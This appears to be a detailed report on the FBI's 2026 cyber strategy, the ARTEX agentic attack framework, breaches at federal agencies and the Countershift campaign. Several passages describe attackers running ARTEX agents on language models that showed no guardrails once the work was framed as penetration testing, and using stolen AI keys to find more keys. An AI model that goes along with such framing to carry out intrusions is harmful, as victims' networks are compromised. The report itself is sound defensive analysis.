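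Members of Congress and former agents have worried that the second Trump administration was curtailing the FBI's cyber work. CyberScoop reported that FBI data released by a senior Senate Democrat suggested that staff, including some from cyber work, were moving to immigration tasks. Leatherman denied this, saying, "We have not moved resources from [the] cyber division". In May, Patel asked Congress for an extra $95.6 million and 152 positions to combat cyber threats, with victim engagement and incident response among the main uses.

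### Why companies hold back

The plan depends on companies telling the FBI what is happening in their networks, and Leatherman complained that they were sharing too little. He told reporters at the summit that he had recently seen "a lot of hesitation", part of a decline in sharing over several years, according to Cybersecurity Dive. He wasn't sure why, but he suggested that some companies doubted the FBI could help much in a cyberattack and others feared what it might tell regulators. He also blamed delays on outside lawyers, who in some cases spent weeks deciding what the bureau could see while the intruders became more entrenched.

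Leatherman and Kristin Grimes, the head of the FBI's Cyber Law Unit, had tried to answer such fears at the start of Winter SHIELD in an episode of the FBI's *Ahead of the Threat* podcast. Grimes said the bureau does not give victims' information to regulators for regulatory purposes and refers regulators who ask for it to the company and its lawyers. Companies also worry that reporters or competitors could obtain their reports through public records requests, and she said the FBI could claim legal exemptions for trade secrets and material it gathers for law enforcement. Some feared that sharing threat data with rivals might break competition law, and she cited a 2014 policy paper in which the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that proper sharing would not.

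The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 puts several of these protections in one statute. It covers technical signs of an attack and defensive measures if the company shares them for a cybersecurity purpose and removes personal information first. A company that does so keeps its attorney-client privilege, for example, and gains some protection against regulatory use of the data. When Leatherman and Grimes recorded the episode, they did not know whether Congress would renew the law, which was due to expire on 30 January 2026, two days after the campaign's launch. Grimes stressed that other protections would survive a lapse. A company that preferred a formal demand could also ask for a subpoena or search warrant, which she called "fast and friendly legal process".

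These assurances cover only part of a company's risk, because they do not bind regulators or customers who might sue. A lawyer who advises delay may be serving the client well, even if the delay helps the attacker and leaves other targets without a warning. The public account of the companies' reasons comes mainly from the FBI, which has an interest in describing them as misunderstandings.

The FBI still has a case for early contact from victims. Leatherman said investigators usually want technical indicators, such as the addresses an attacker used, rather than customer records or business secrets. Investigators can compare these indicators with classified material and other victims' reports, which a private incident-response firm cannot do. He credited the response to Salt Typhoon, the Chinese campaign against telecommunications companies, to victims who shared what they saw almost in real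 time.

The bureau used to withhold information too, often keeping technical details private to avoid alerting the hackers it was watching. Leatherman told reporters that this had changed and that the new rule was to "share until it hurts". Agents must now justify keeping a warning from a potential victim for the sake of an operation. Companies that receive useful warnings early may become less doubtful about the FBI's value, although this would not reduce their fear of regulators.

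A White House memorandum issued in August will let private companies take part in hacking operations against foreign cybercriminals. According to Cybersecurity Dive, experts are concerned that uncoordinated attacks could disrupt the FBI's surveillance of the same targets. Leatherman said that companies would not choose the targets, and that the Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security would approve and supervise the work.

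### The FBI's own use of AI

In the strategy, the FBI promises to use AI to sort large datasets, analyse malicious software, map attackers' servers, help identify who is responsible and decide which victims to warn first. The last use directly affects how soon victims are warned. When agents seize a server with records of thousands of stolen passwords, software could match the accounts to organisations and put hospitals at the top of the list. The bureau also plans to "rapidly adopt agentic AI", meaning systems that carry out several steps on their own, for defence and disruption. It wants other tools to detect, divert and deceive intruders, according to passages that CyberScoop quotes.

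FBI officials have given different accounts of the bureau's adoption of AI. The Washington Examiner's *Kash Patel says he uses AI everywhere at the FBI* (2026) quotes Patel as writing in May that AI "had no role" at the bureau when he arrived and was now "central to everything we do". Leatherman gave a more modest account, saying that the FBI had been slower to adopt AI because its sensitive data needed protection and oversight, according to Briefly's summary of his remarks. Investigative files can contain victims' private records, classified intelligence and trial evidence, so an agent can't simply paste them into a commercial chatbot.

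The strategy keeps some of those limits. ExecutiveGov reports that human review and legal controls will govern the bureau's AI tools. Attackers don't have to follow such rules, and they can tolerate a model that is often wrong, as the group that used Claude did in 2025. If an FBI model names the wrong company as a victim, the result may be an unnecessary phone call. The time spent on human review is easier to justify when a model identifies who carried out an attack, because a mistake could lead agents to seize an innocent person's server.

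## July to November 2026: the ARTEX attack tool and the FBI's warning

When the FBI published its strategy in September, attackers were already using ARTEX, an agentic attack framework that anyone could download. A developer using the name "Autumn-27" had released it that summer on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The FBI's FLASH of 13 November, *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), and Marchive's *Test d’intrusion* (2026) date the release to July, while Greig's *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (2026) gives August. The FBI estimates that ARTEX gathered 1,500 to 2,000 stars, which are GitHub users' bookmarks, within ten weeks. If those weeks ended when the developer withdrew the code on 8 October, the release came around 30 July, so the two dates may be only days apart.

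The developer said ARTEX was for learning, research and authorised penetration testing. Attackers began using it almost immediately, and the FBI says the first malicious campaigns began no later than August. On 8 October the developer posted a statement acknowledging the abuse, denying responsibility for any crimes and announcing that the project would become closed source, with no more public versions. In *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents*, Greig (2026) adds that press reports had identified the developer as a Chinese cybersecurity engineer, and that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson denied any knowledge of the attacks.

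Withdrawing the code did little to stop its use, because other people already had copies that nobody can now recall. Some had published modified versions, known as forks. Researchers at the firm Infrawatch have counted more than 130 variants, according to *Microsoft Says Chinese and North Korean State Hackers Are Now Running AI* (Faisal, 2026). The FBI also mentions archived copies, localised versions and a commercial edition called ARTEX PRO. In November the Chinese security company ThreatBook claimed to own the tool.

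### How ARTEX works

The operator opens a control panel, called the console, in a web browser and types a goal in ordinary language. A "planner" agent divides the goal into steps whose results the software can check, and "worker" agents pick a suitable tool for each step and run it. Several workers can run at once, on one target or many.

ARTEX relies on an outside language model, chosen by the operator, to do its reasoning. The FBI lists Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, DeepSeek, GLM, Grok and Kimi among the compatible models. Analysis cited in the FLASH found that ARTEX installations under attackers' control mostly used Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family. The FLASH gives three reasons: these models are capable enough, they cost relatively little, and they showed no observable guardrails when the operator described the work as penetration testing.

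This makes ARTEX harder to cut off than the espionage campaign of 2025. Those attackers depended on Claude, so Anthropic could end their access by banning their accounts, but an ARTEX operator who loses one model can connect another. Some operators also don't pay for the model. According to Greig, Amazon found Chinese-linked groups using ARTEX to steal the keys that give customers access to AI models. The groups used those keys to run the agents that searched for more keys.

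Faisal reports that Microsoft, which has published several studies of ARTEX, stressed that the tool introduces no new attack techniques. It runs familiar penetration-testing programs one after another. Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* (2026) similarly describes such frameworks in general as automating and connecting existing steps, which speeds up intrusions and lowers the skill an attacker needs.

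### The FLASH of 13 November

The FBI warned that "a variety of malicious cyber actors" had used ARTEX against organisations around the world. It named ten sectors: financial services, government, technology, defence, semiconductors, energy, health care, manufacturing, telecommunications and law. The list covers targets worldwide, so attackers may not have hit US organisations in all ten.

The bureau described five risks. A small group can run several intrusions at once, and attackers with little expertise can attempt complex operations. ARTEX is also good at finding systems that get less attention than a company's main website, such as supplier portals, staff applications and old services that nobody has switched off. Checking hundreds of these is tedious for a person, but automation makes it easy.

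The fourth risk concerns suppliers. Agents can map which organisations trust one another's systems, then enter a well-defended company through a weaker partner. In one case they found exposed cloud credentials and altered systems used to distribute iPhone apps. The last risk is that attackers can reach their goal before defenders organise a response, even though ARTEX produces a lot of suspicious traffic and may set off alarms.

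The FLASH also includes a long table of observed techniques, most of them familiar to security teams. They include exploiting weak administrator passwords, passwords left in a website's code, stolen remote-access settings and web services that don't require a login. The ten actions of Operation Winter SHIELD cover many of these gaps, which supports FBI officials' earlier argument that basic security still works. In at least one intrusion, security software on the victim's machines blocked the agents from reaching the servers that manage the network's accounts. But the agents also listed Windows machines that lacked a particular security product, so protecting most of an organisation's computers may only divert the attack to the rest.

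Much of the summary in the FLASH seems to rest on research that others had already published, which the FBI cites in numbered notes. A figure that appears in both a company's report and the FLASH may therefore have only one source.

### The South Korean thefts

The FBI singled out two campaigns. In the first, attackers seeking money broke into South Korean financial institutions and took personal information on about 67,000 people. That figure doesn't measure how many people lost money, and the FBI's summary doesn't give the number of institutions.

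Greig writes that these break-ins, and others at Japanese companies, became national scandals. The security firm Zscaler reported in October that attacks with ARTEX had spread beyond South Korea to dozens of industries in several countries.

### ConnectWise: access or attempted sign-ins?

The second campaign involved ConnectWise, a US company whose customers include firms that manage computers for other businesses. Its Cloud Backup service copies data from Microsoft 365, Microsoft's online email and office software, and needs standing permission to enter each customer's "tenant", the customer's separate area of Microsoft 365. The service logs in with a machine identity, which belongs to a program, so no employee has to type a password or approve the login.

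Microsoft attributed the attack to Storm-0940, a group it considers aligned with the Chinese state. Kapko (2026) reports in *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group* that the group first tried common passwords on 327 accounts at eight organisations from 10 to 14 October. Microsoft recorded more than 151,000 failed logins and no successful ones. Nearly 98% of the activity produced a lockout response, according to Greig, so the software was mostly trying passwords on accounts that had already stopped accepting them, and its speed helped little.

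The next day the group turned to ConnectWise. Microsoft assessed that the attackers had gained control of the credentials of several ConnectWise applications and used them to sign in to customers' tenants. In some tenants, AI agents then studied the user directory, added their own credentials and changed privileges. The added credentials can keep working after the customer disconnects ConnectWise, as Antipov (2026) notes in *Трёх часов хватило до захвата облака. Microsoft раскрыла операцию Storm-0940*, a Russian report on Microsoft's findings. ConnectWise cut the compromised connections on 17 October and suspended three services. It began restoring them in phases four days later, and said it had found no sign that anyone had accessed the backups themselves.

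Early and later copies of the FLASH differ on whether the attackers got into customers' tenants or only tried to sign in. An early copy states that the compromise "enabled access to more than 2,250 downstream tenants". On 17 November, gHale (2026), in *ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework Advisory*, still used that wording. Two days later, JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), a local news site's reprint of the FLASH, had "attempted sign-ins to more than 2,250 downstream tenants" instead. The FBI therefore probably corrected the document between 17 and 19 November, though it may have done so earlier if gHale was working from a copy a few days old.

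The later wording should stand because it matches Microsoft's findings. In October, EconoTimes' *Microsoft Links ConnectWise Cloud Backup Compromise to AI-Assisted Attacks* (2026) reported that the group had used the ConnectWise identities "to attempt sign-ins" at that many tenants. Microsoft's November report also described only attempts, according to Bureau of AI's *Microsoft said Chinese and North Korean state hackers, including Salt Typhoon* (2026).

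The number of tenants the attackers entered is unknown. Microsoft said only that "multiple customer environments" showed signs of further activity, and added that a successful sign-in does not prove that anyone read or stole data. *ConnectWise CTO On Cloud Backup Cyberattack* (Haranas, 2026) reports that a ConnectWise executive talked about helping "thousands" of affected partners. But ConnectWise had suspended the service for everyone, so that figure could include partners that lost their backups for days but had no intruder.

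Microsoft wrote that Storm-0940 reached the 2,250 tenants "at 2,900 sign-in attempts per minute". In Kapko's and Antipov's more detailed accounts, 2,900 a minute was the peak rate of the failed password guessing at eight organisations, before the ConnectWise sign-ins began. Microsoft seems to have combined the number of tenants from one operation with the sign-in rate from the other.

### Privileged access in under three hours

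The most widely repeated claim about ARTEX is that some intruders went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in less than three hours. The FBI included it in the FLASH, and Brett Leatherman repeated it in the launch video for Countershift.

The three-hour figure almost certainly comes from Microsoft. The FLASH gives it the same note number as the ConnectWise case, and both appeared in press coverage of Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026), published on 21 October. The figure has therefore been stated three times, probably from one set of evidence. The FBI may have seen similar speeds in its own investigations, but the FLASH does not cite any.

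It is also unclear how many cases Microsoft had. Greig writes of "multiple instances" and Antipov of several confirmed ones, but neither gives a number. All of them involved Storm-0940, an experienced group active since 2021. The FBI refers to "some intrusions" without including that detail, so a reader could easily take the figure to describe ARTEX users in general.

These examples also cover only successful intrusions. Microsoft wrote that "the majority of the targeting wasn't successful", although the group gained lasting privileged access at "many" organisations in a short time. Without the number of attempts, or the times for the slower successes, nobody can work out how long a typical intrusion takes or how likely one is to succeed.

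Microsoft's figure would be easier to interpret if we knew when the timing started, because an attacker may study an industry for weeks before "initial targeting" of one company. It would also help to know how the attackers got in. If the fast cases were ConnectWise customers, the intruders entered through an application that already had high privileges, and a person working by hand might also have been quick. Microsoft does not compare its figure with the same group's speed before it had ARTEX.

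Even so, the claim is believable. On 1 December Microsoft published a timeline of a break-in at an internet provider, in which the intruder used CyberStrikeAI, a framework similar to ARTEX. According to Decipher's *The Age of AI Framework Intrusions is Here* (2026), the operation was searching subscriber records within seven minutes of the first command that investigators recovered, and by 13 minutes it had placed malicious files on three more servers. Microsoft warned that the timings exclude preparation, and the intruder already had a way into the first server when the count began. They still show that a framework can do a lot in well under three hours once it is inside.

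An even shorter time has started to circulate. Faisal opens his article by saying that state-backed groups have in some cases reached privileged access "in a matter of minutes". Further down, he attributes to Microsoft the more careful claim that ARTEX can gain that access within minutes, depending on its configuration and the target's defences, and that it took under three hours in some observed cases. The figure of minutes describes what the tool could do against a weak target.

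A security team can reasonably plan for three hours as a demanding case, because a response that works against a fast attack will also work against a slow one.

### Counting consoles

Estimates of how far ARTEX has spread mostly come from internet scans, which can detect the tool because many operators leave its console open to the public internet. Lake (2026) reported in *ARTEX* on 5 November that the scanning company Censys had detected 1,465 hosts (computers with their own internet address) running exposed copies. The figure in the FLASH was over 1,600 as of early November, which Greig also traces to Censys. A later crawl found 8,427.

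The last count is more than five times the FBI's. ARTEX may well have spread that fast, since forks were multiplying and the FBI's warning drew attention to the tool. But the counts are comparable only if the scans measured the same thing. A scan that also includes renamed forks, or that counts every address where a console has ever appeared instead of only those online on a given day, will give a higher count even if there are no new users.

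Neither number shows how many attackers there are, because one criminal can run many consoles and a group can share one. Some consoles will belong to professional testers using ARTEX as its developer says he intended, to researchers studying it, or to curious people who installed it and forgot about it. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* reported that at least a tenth of the exposed copies Censys found were alongside other malicious tools. The presence of those tools is a better sign of bad intent than ARTEX alone, though penetration testers keep them too.

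The scans also miss careful operators, who put the console behind a firewall or on a private network, so the FBI expects the total to be "significantly higher." State-backed groups, which worry the FBI most, are probably more careful than other attackers, so they may be the least likely to appear in either count.

### The groups Microsoft identified

Microsoft's reports give a better idea of who uses ARTEX, although they cover only the groups its analysts recognised. *ARTEX abuse expands as cybercriminals target financial sector* (Microsoft, 2026), from early November, describes a financially motivated group in Cambodia that Microsoft calls Storm-3358, which began attacking financial organisations with the tool in October. *Financially motivated threat cluster uses AI-enabled tools against banking sector* (Jones, 2026) adds that the group's victims were banks and other firms in Southeast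 Asia and elsewhere. The attackers combined ARTEX with conventional tools, got in through flaws in web applications and then installed programs that let them control the machines remotely.

On 25 November, Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) named six groups. The table combines that list with Faisal's account of their links and records.

| Group | Link | Known for |
|---|---|---|
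| Storm-0940 | China, state-aligned | The ConnectWise compromise |
| Storm-3358 | Based in Cambodia, with links to China | Attacks on banks for money |
| Salt Typhoon | China, state-backed | Break-ins at AT&T, Verizon and US government systems |
| Crystal Typhoon | China, state-backed | Attacks on network devices |
| Onyx Sleet | North Korea, state-backed | Cryptocurrency theft and espionage |
| Pearl Sleet | North Korea, state-backed | Cryptocurrency theft and espionage |

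Microsoft describes Storm-3358 as financially motivated, though some headlines called all six state hackers. Faisal lists other campaigns linked to ARTEX, against financial institutions in India, the British domain registrar 123 Reg and the European Commission. The security firm CrowdStrike separately found an espionage group using the tool against high-value targets. Its *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) reports that the group paired ARTEX with DeepSeek and a second commercial model.

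These findings are in some tension with the FBI's warning that ARTEX lets people with minimal expertise carry out complex operations. Most of the named groups were capable long before ARTEX existed, and Salt Typhoon had broken into US telephone companies without it. Novices are harder to identify, and security companies are less likely to report on them, so their absence from the list doesn't show that they aren't using the tool. But there is much stronger public evidence that ARTEX makes skilled attackers faster than that it makes unskilled ones dangerous.

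The list also bears on a 2025 argument that noisy automated attacks would suit spies who care more about reaching many targets than about staying hidden. Several Chinese groups have adopted ARTEX even though it is noisy.

### How much humans still direct

The FBI writes that ARTEX needs "minimal human interaction beyond initial objective setting", and Microsoft describes it similarly. Both describe how much human involvement the tool requires, but operators may still choose to watch it, stop an agent that is wasting time, or take over at a delicate moment.

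Amazon's security chief, CJ Moses, went further, writing that frameworks such as ARTEX had moved from experiments to sustained offensive operations "that run with minimal human intervention". His claim is about real campaigns, and a good example is the scheme that used stolen keys to run the search for more keys. The task is repetitive, the software can easily test whether a key works, and a mistake has almost no consequences for the thief.

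Other campaigns look more like the work of people using faster tools. In its summary of the November report, Microsoft says the six groups used ARTEX to "accelerate their existing workflows" in scanning networks, attacking passwords and exploiting web applications. Storm-3358 kept its conventional tools. In the ConnectWise case, Microsoft credited ARTEX with speeding up the scanning, the password guessing and the abuse of applications in customers' tenants. It is unclear from press accounts whether agents or people obtained the ConnectWise credentials, which made the rest of the attack possible, or who decided to go after a supplier after four days of failed guessing.

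The break-in at the internet provider gives the most detailed picture of how a human and the software may divide the work. When one probe failed, the software increased its wait from six seconds to eight and tried again. When the victim's network blocked a direct connection to the outside, the software found another route within minutes. Decipher concludes that a human may have guided the operation while the individual steps ran at machine speed.

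Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how much of an ARTEX attack the AI carries out, as Anthropic did for Claude's share of the 2025 espionage campaign. Anthropic could study that campaign because all the requests went through its own model, whereas ARTEX operators spread theirs over many models and companies. The analysis cited in the FLASH covered installations that attackers controlled. If those installations kept records of what the operators typed, researchers could count how often a person stepped in.

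Present evidence suggests that people still choose the victims and goals and decide what to do with stolen data, while agents increasingly handle the technical steps in between. Anthropic described a similar division of work a year earlier, but the 2025 group had to build its own framework, and ARTEX users can download one.

The human role also matters less to a victim than it might seem, because an operator can make one decision in the evening and leave agents working on dozens of networks overnight. Microsoft pointed out that agents work through weekends and holidays, and ConnectWise had to shut down its services on a Saturday, 17 October.

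## November 2026: breaches at US agencies and the launch of Countershift

In the second half of November 2026, news broke of intrusions at several US government bodies, including the FBI itself. The press linked some of them to ARTEX, mostly on weak evidence. The news came during a run of technology failures that had already alarmed the public, though officials blamed those on maintenance rather than hackers. The FBI launched Countershift on 30 November, six days after the breach at the intelligence agencies became public.

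### The breach at the intelligence agencies

On 24 November The New York Times reported that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and at least two other spy agencies had recently discovered a breach. The others were the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the country's intelligence agencies, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which studies satellite images and maps. According to *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (2026), The Straits Times' reprint of the article, intruders had entered a system that searches public, unclassified material for intelligence. The reporters' sources said classified information was never in danger, and one said the agencies had resolved the problem.

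The agencies have confirmed very little. The CIA declined to comment, and the geospatial agency did not respond. An official at the director's office said only that critical capabilities had not been disrupted. *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI* (Starks, 2026) cites an unnamed source who confirmed the breach and said no other systems were at risk.

Even unclassified data of this kind can be valuable to a foreign government. Ben Bernstein of the security firm Huntress told Starks that an intruder could learn about US intelligence priorities and blind spots from what analysts were searching for. He added that such systems are hard to secure because they have to stay open to the public internet.

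The link to ARTEX comes from some of the Times's anonymous sources, who believed the hackers had used it. Investigators did not know who the hackers were, but two sources said early signs, including the use of ARTEX, pointed to China. Its use is weak evidence, because anyone could download the tool until October and copies still circulate. But four of the six groups that Microsoft has caught using ARTEX have links to China, so its use may make Chinese involvement slightly more likely.

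### The Treasury, the College Board and the Agriculture Department

Also on 24 November, the Treasury Department's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) posted a notice on the website where banks file reports, including reports of suspicious transactions that help investigators find money laundering. In the notice, FinCEN confirmed "unauthorized access to a limited subset of its systems" (quoted in Greig, 2026, *Treasury's FinCEN takes systems offline after cybersecurity incident*).

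A FinCEN spokesperson said that the FBI and CISA were helping to investigate. Investigators had so far found no evidence that the intruders reached the database of banks' reports or the one that records who really owns companies. FinCEN took some systems offline but kept the filing website running, and it asked banks with urgent reports for law enforcement to call a hotline. According to *FinCEN hack* (Constantin, 2026), the agency has given filers until 30 December but has not said what the hack exposed.

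FinCEN's statement is the clearest official confirmation of any of these breaches, but the passages Greig quotes do not name a tool or a culprit. In his report on the Countershift launch, Otto writes that the breaches at the CIA, the Treasury and the College Board "have all been linked to use of ARTEX", but he does not say who linked them.

The College Board is the nonprofit that runs the SAT, a university entrance test. Otto had earlier reported that it limited its services while investigating a security incident. Its connection to ARTEX therefore also comes from a press report, though Otto may have had a source he did not name in the later article.

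An Agriculture Department employee told the Times that the department took some internal applications offline because of an incident it discovered in the week of 16 November. Skinner writes that the department itself reported an incident affecting its systems. Neither account links the incident to ARTEX.

CNN reported that hackers had also breached the FBI's National Crime Information Center, a database that police forces across the country use to share information about suspects. On 20 November FBI director Kash Patel wrote on X that "America's cybersecurity is stronger under this administration", according to Matthews. The next day President Donald Trump appeared to confirm the database breach in a telephone interview with Fox News, saying, "I don't like that." Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said the bureau was handling the incident "in the ordinary course". These accounts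 do not connect the breach to ARTEX either.

Attackers may well have used ARTEX against some of these bodies, since the FBI's FLASH of 13 November listed government among the sectors under attack. But the FBI named no victims when it warned on 5 December about AI-enabled campaigns against government and law enforcement. For now, the November breaches are good evidence that federal agencies were vulnerable, but they offer little evidence of what AI contributed.

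### Outages that officials did not blame on hackers

In the same month, several large technology failures disrupted banks and Microsoft services, grounded flights across the country, and took down the NSA's internal classified network for days. Matthews reports that the failures raised fears of a coordinated attack, and Fox News asked Trump about reports that some Americans were stockpiling food and water.

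Officials consistently denied that hackers were responsible. Clayton told a congressional committee on 18 November that the failures were "separate service outages associated with maintenance and technical changes". Christopher Raia, the FBI's deputy director, said federal cyber experts had helped examine the outages and found no sign of malicious activity. Officials traced the flight groundings to router maintenance, and the NSA said scheduled maintenance had caused its problems.

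Starks lists the NSA among the security agencies that had recently suffered intrusions. He may have meant a separate incident or counted the network failure as a breach, which would contradict the official explanation.

AI may still have played an indirect part in the outages. The White House said companies appeared to have caused them by fixing vulnerabilities and upgrading old systems, and officials told the Times that in some cases AI was finding flaws that needed quick fixes. In September an FBI official had urged organisations to install fixes continuously instead of once a quarter, but the outages showed that installing them quickly without enough testing can break working services. A hospital or an airline has to weigh the risk of an attack against the risk that a fix will disrupt its work.

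### The White House's "whole-of-government effort"

On the evening of 25 November, the day before Thanksgiving, the Trump administration announced a "coordinated, whole-of-government effort" on cybersecurity. The White House's *President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to Protect America’s Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes work to modernise federal systems, strengthen the country's defences and protect infrastructure.

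Recent attacks on military and government agencies prompted Countershift, according to Sanders's *FBI launches new plan to protect Americans from cyberattacks* (2026). Caputo attributes it to the growing seriousness of cyber threats in the age of AI. The outages were probably also a reason, since the administration was under pressure to show that it had federal technology under control. Trump had removed his national cyber director after criticism over the outages and temporarily put Clayton in the post. The White House was also reorganising how it makes cyber policy and runs operations, according to Federal News Network's *Treasury FinCEN systems latest to be hit by cyber incident* (2026).

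Caputo presents Countershift as part of this wider effort, but neither he nor Sanders mentions the White House giving the FBI a specific task or any money for it. The FBI probably planned most of the campaign before the announcement. The campaign launched only five days later, with a holiday weekend in between, and the bureau had a web page, a video and a role for every field office ready by the Monday. In its September strategy, the bureau had already told all field offices to prioritize "building direct relationships with local businesses and organizations".

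### CISA and the AI task force

CISA has been less visible in the administration's AI security plans than its usual role would suggest. On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, civil society groups and critical infrastructure operators. In *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, Geller (2026) pointed out that CISA was "nowhere to be seen" in the project.

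Four weeks later, little seemed to have changed. Experts warned in *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) that without CISA, the group could stumble in working with infrastructure operators. CISA already works with those operators, so a task force without it would have to rebuild many of those relationships or rely on another agency's.

Geller describes CISA as missing from public discussions of the task force, though its staff may be advising the group privately. The agency also continued its normal work, joining the FinCEN investigation in November, and it is one of the FBI's two named partners in Countershift.

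Still, the administration now has two efforts aimed at some of the same organisations. The task force is supposed to coordinate the government's engagement with infrastructure operators, and the FBI is approaching many of them through its field offices. A water utility could hear from both, and from CISA's own staff. Reports on the launch do not explain how the three will divide the work.

### The launch on 30 November

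Caputo broke the news of Countershift in an Axios exclusive on Monday 30 November. The FBI put up a web page on the six shifts and countershifts, along with Leatherman's video introducing the campaign.

Jones says Countershift aims to help companies and other organisations counter AI-enabled attacks and build "operational resilience", the ability to keep working through an attack and recover afterwards. Otto puts more emphasis on speed. He says the FBI is concerned with how quickly attackers can take control of a network and how an organisation can contain them without interrupting essential services.

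These two concerns can conflict. The surest way to stop an intruder is often to disconnect the affected machines, but a hospital or power company may need those machines to keep its service running. Managers have little time to weigh that choice during a fast attack, which is why the FBI wants to reach them as well as technical staff.

In the video, Leatherman used ARTEX as his main example. He also said attackers were getting in through trusted suppliers, as they had in the ConnectWise case.

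"No defense stops every intrusion," he said, then asked viewers to report any suspected intrusions.

### Dates, field offices and partners

The period from 30 November to 1 March is 91 days, so "90-day" is slightly rounded. It includes Christmas and New Year, when many organisations have fewer people at work and postpone meetings. This makes outreach harder, but a short-staffed security team would also most need a plan during the holidays.

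Caputo reports that all 55 FBI field offices are taking part, but the bureau's September strategy and Matthews both give the number of offices as 56. None of them explains the difference. The FBI could have merged or closed an office during the autumn, or its staff could be counting in two ways. The lower figure could also be an error. Constantin and Sanders agree with Caputo, but both rely on his article for details of the campaign, so they don't independently confirm his figure. The discrepancy has no obvious effect on the advice or on who can get it.

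CISA and the NSA have a supporting role. Caputo writes that the campaign will "tap expertise" from both agencies and from the FBI's own staff. It is unclear from the launch reports whether either agency is sending people to meet businesses or has mainly helped to write the advice, so a company that contacts the campaign will probably deal with the FBI.

### Who can take part and how to get help

The FBI has set almost no limits on who can take part. Caputo's list runs from Fortune 100 companies to family businesses, and includes banks, utilities, police departments and county governments. Constantin writes that "anyone can join", but the reports do not mention an application or membership conditions. Taking part seems to mean using the published advice, talking to a field office, or both.

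Leatherman said an organisation that suspects an intrusion can contact its local FBI field office or file a report with IC3 at ic3.gov. The field office seems the better choice while an attacker is still inside, because an agent can ask questions at once. IC3 is useful for recording the details, and for victims who do not know which office covers them.

The FBI has hundreds of smaller outposts, called resident agencies, in towns far from its field offices, so distance matters less than the number of field offices might suggest. According to its strategy, the FBI can send specialised cyber staff within hours of a significant incident. Most small businesses would probably not qualify, and would instead get advice by telephone and pay a private firm to do the repairs.

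The help available to an organisation before an attack is less clear. Caputo writes that the FBI will help to identify and combat six areas of vulnerability. This could mean that agents go through a utility's weak points with its engineers, or just give a talk and a link to the web page. The first would be much more useful to a county with one IT employee, but would take the FBI far more time.

### Why the FBI wants to meet businesses earlier

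The bureau has practical reasons for wanting to know businesses before an attack. Agents might, for example, seize a criminal's server and find a working password for a small manufacturer. They would need to reach someone there who can disable the account, but the number on the company's website may lead to a sales desk that closes at five. Whoever answers may also suspect a scam, especially after years of FBI warnings about people who pose as officials. If an agent already has the IT manager's mobile number, and the manager knows the agent, the warning can take minutes.

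The FBI makes a similar argument in its strategy. It wants to build relationships in advance so that it "will know the right points of contact" when it has intelligence to share. It also notes that early contact after an attack helps preserve evidence.

The other benefit is that a company can settle legal questions before an attack, which would avoid some of the delays that Leatherman blames on outside lawyers. For example, a company could agree with its lawyers in December that it will hand over technical details such as the attacker's internet addresses.

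The main obstacle is the number of organisations to reach. Winter SHIELD held about 600 engagements in 60 days, or about 11 per field office. At the same rate, Countershift would hold roughly 900 by 1 March. The United States has about 3,000 county governments, so agents would reach fewer than a third of them even if they met nobody else.

Field offices can reach more people by speaking to trade associations, chambers of commerce and the companies that manage computers for small firms. One session with such a company could help protect hundreds of its customers, but it would not give each of them a personal contact at the FBI, which was supposed to be the advantage of working through field offices.

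The campaign may add to the FBI's caseload at first, because companies that know an agent are more likely to report intrusions they would once have handled privately. A rise in reports during the winter could mean more attacks, successful outreach, or both.

### How the design differs from Winter SHIELD

Countershift has much in common with Winter SHIELD, but the FBI has organised the new campaign around what attackers are doing differently rather than around a general list of good practices.

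| | Operation Winter SHIELD | Countershift |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | Two months from 28 January 2026 | 30 November 2026 to 1 March 2027 |
| Main concern | Common weaknesses that criminals and foreign states exploit | Faster attacks that use AI |
| Advice | Ten actions, with one promoted each week | Six actions, each answering a change in attackers' methods |
| Field offices | Joined over several weeks, eventually all 56 | All 55 from the start |
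| Partners | US and foreign partners helped develop the advice | CISA and the NSA contribute expertise |

The field offices' early involvement may be the most useful change. During Winter SHIELD, MeriTalk reported that offices were still joining after the launch, including Seattle, Philadelphia and Anchorage in a single week. Businesses near offices that joined late had less time to benefit from the campaign. Every office is taking part in Countershift from the first day and has an extra month, so agents have more time for second meetings, where they could find out whether an organisation had acted on the advice.

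The FBI justifies both campaigns by citing its investigations. Leatherman said the Winter SHIELD advice reflected gaps the bureau sees "in nearly every breach we work". An unnamed official involved in Countershift told Caputo that investigations show "how adversaries get in and where defenses gave way", and that the campaign turns those lessons into actions.

This reasoning is sound, but the FBI has had much less time to learn about the newest attacks than about stolen passwords, hacked suppliers and impostors, which it has known about for years. The first malicious campaigns with ARTEX date from about August, so its investigators had at most four months of such cases before the launch, many of them overseas. The FBI's advice on the older problems is therefore likely to be better tested than its advice on stopping an AI agent during an attack.

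### Is it the "first of its kind"?

*FBI Launches 'Countershift'* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Patel calling the campaign "a first of its kind 90 day national cyber defense campaign". The statement Caputo quotes leaves out "first of its kind".

The FBI had used nearly the same words ten months earlier. In its notes for an episode of the *Ahead of the Threat* podcast, it called Winter SHIELD "the FBI's first-of-its-kind campaign" on the most common ways companies fall victim to cyberattacks. Like Countershift, Winter SHIELD was national, involved every field office and focused on prevention. CyberScoop described it at the time as the bureau's most public cyber campaign yet.

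CISA ran a similar campaign in 2022 called Shields Up, which urged US organisations of every size to prepare for Russian cyberattacks around the invasion of Ukraine.

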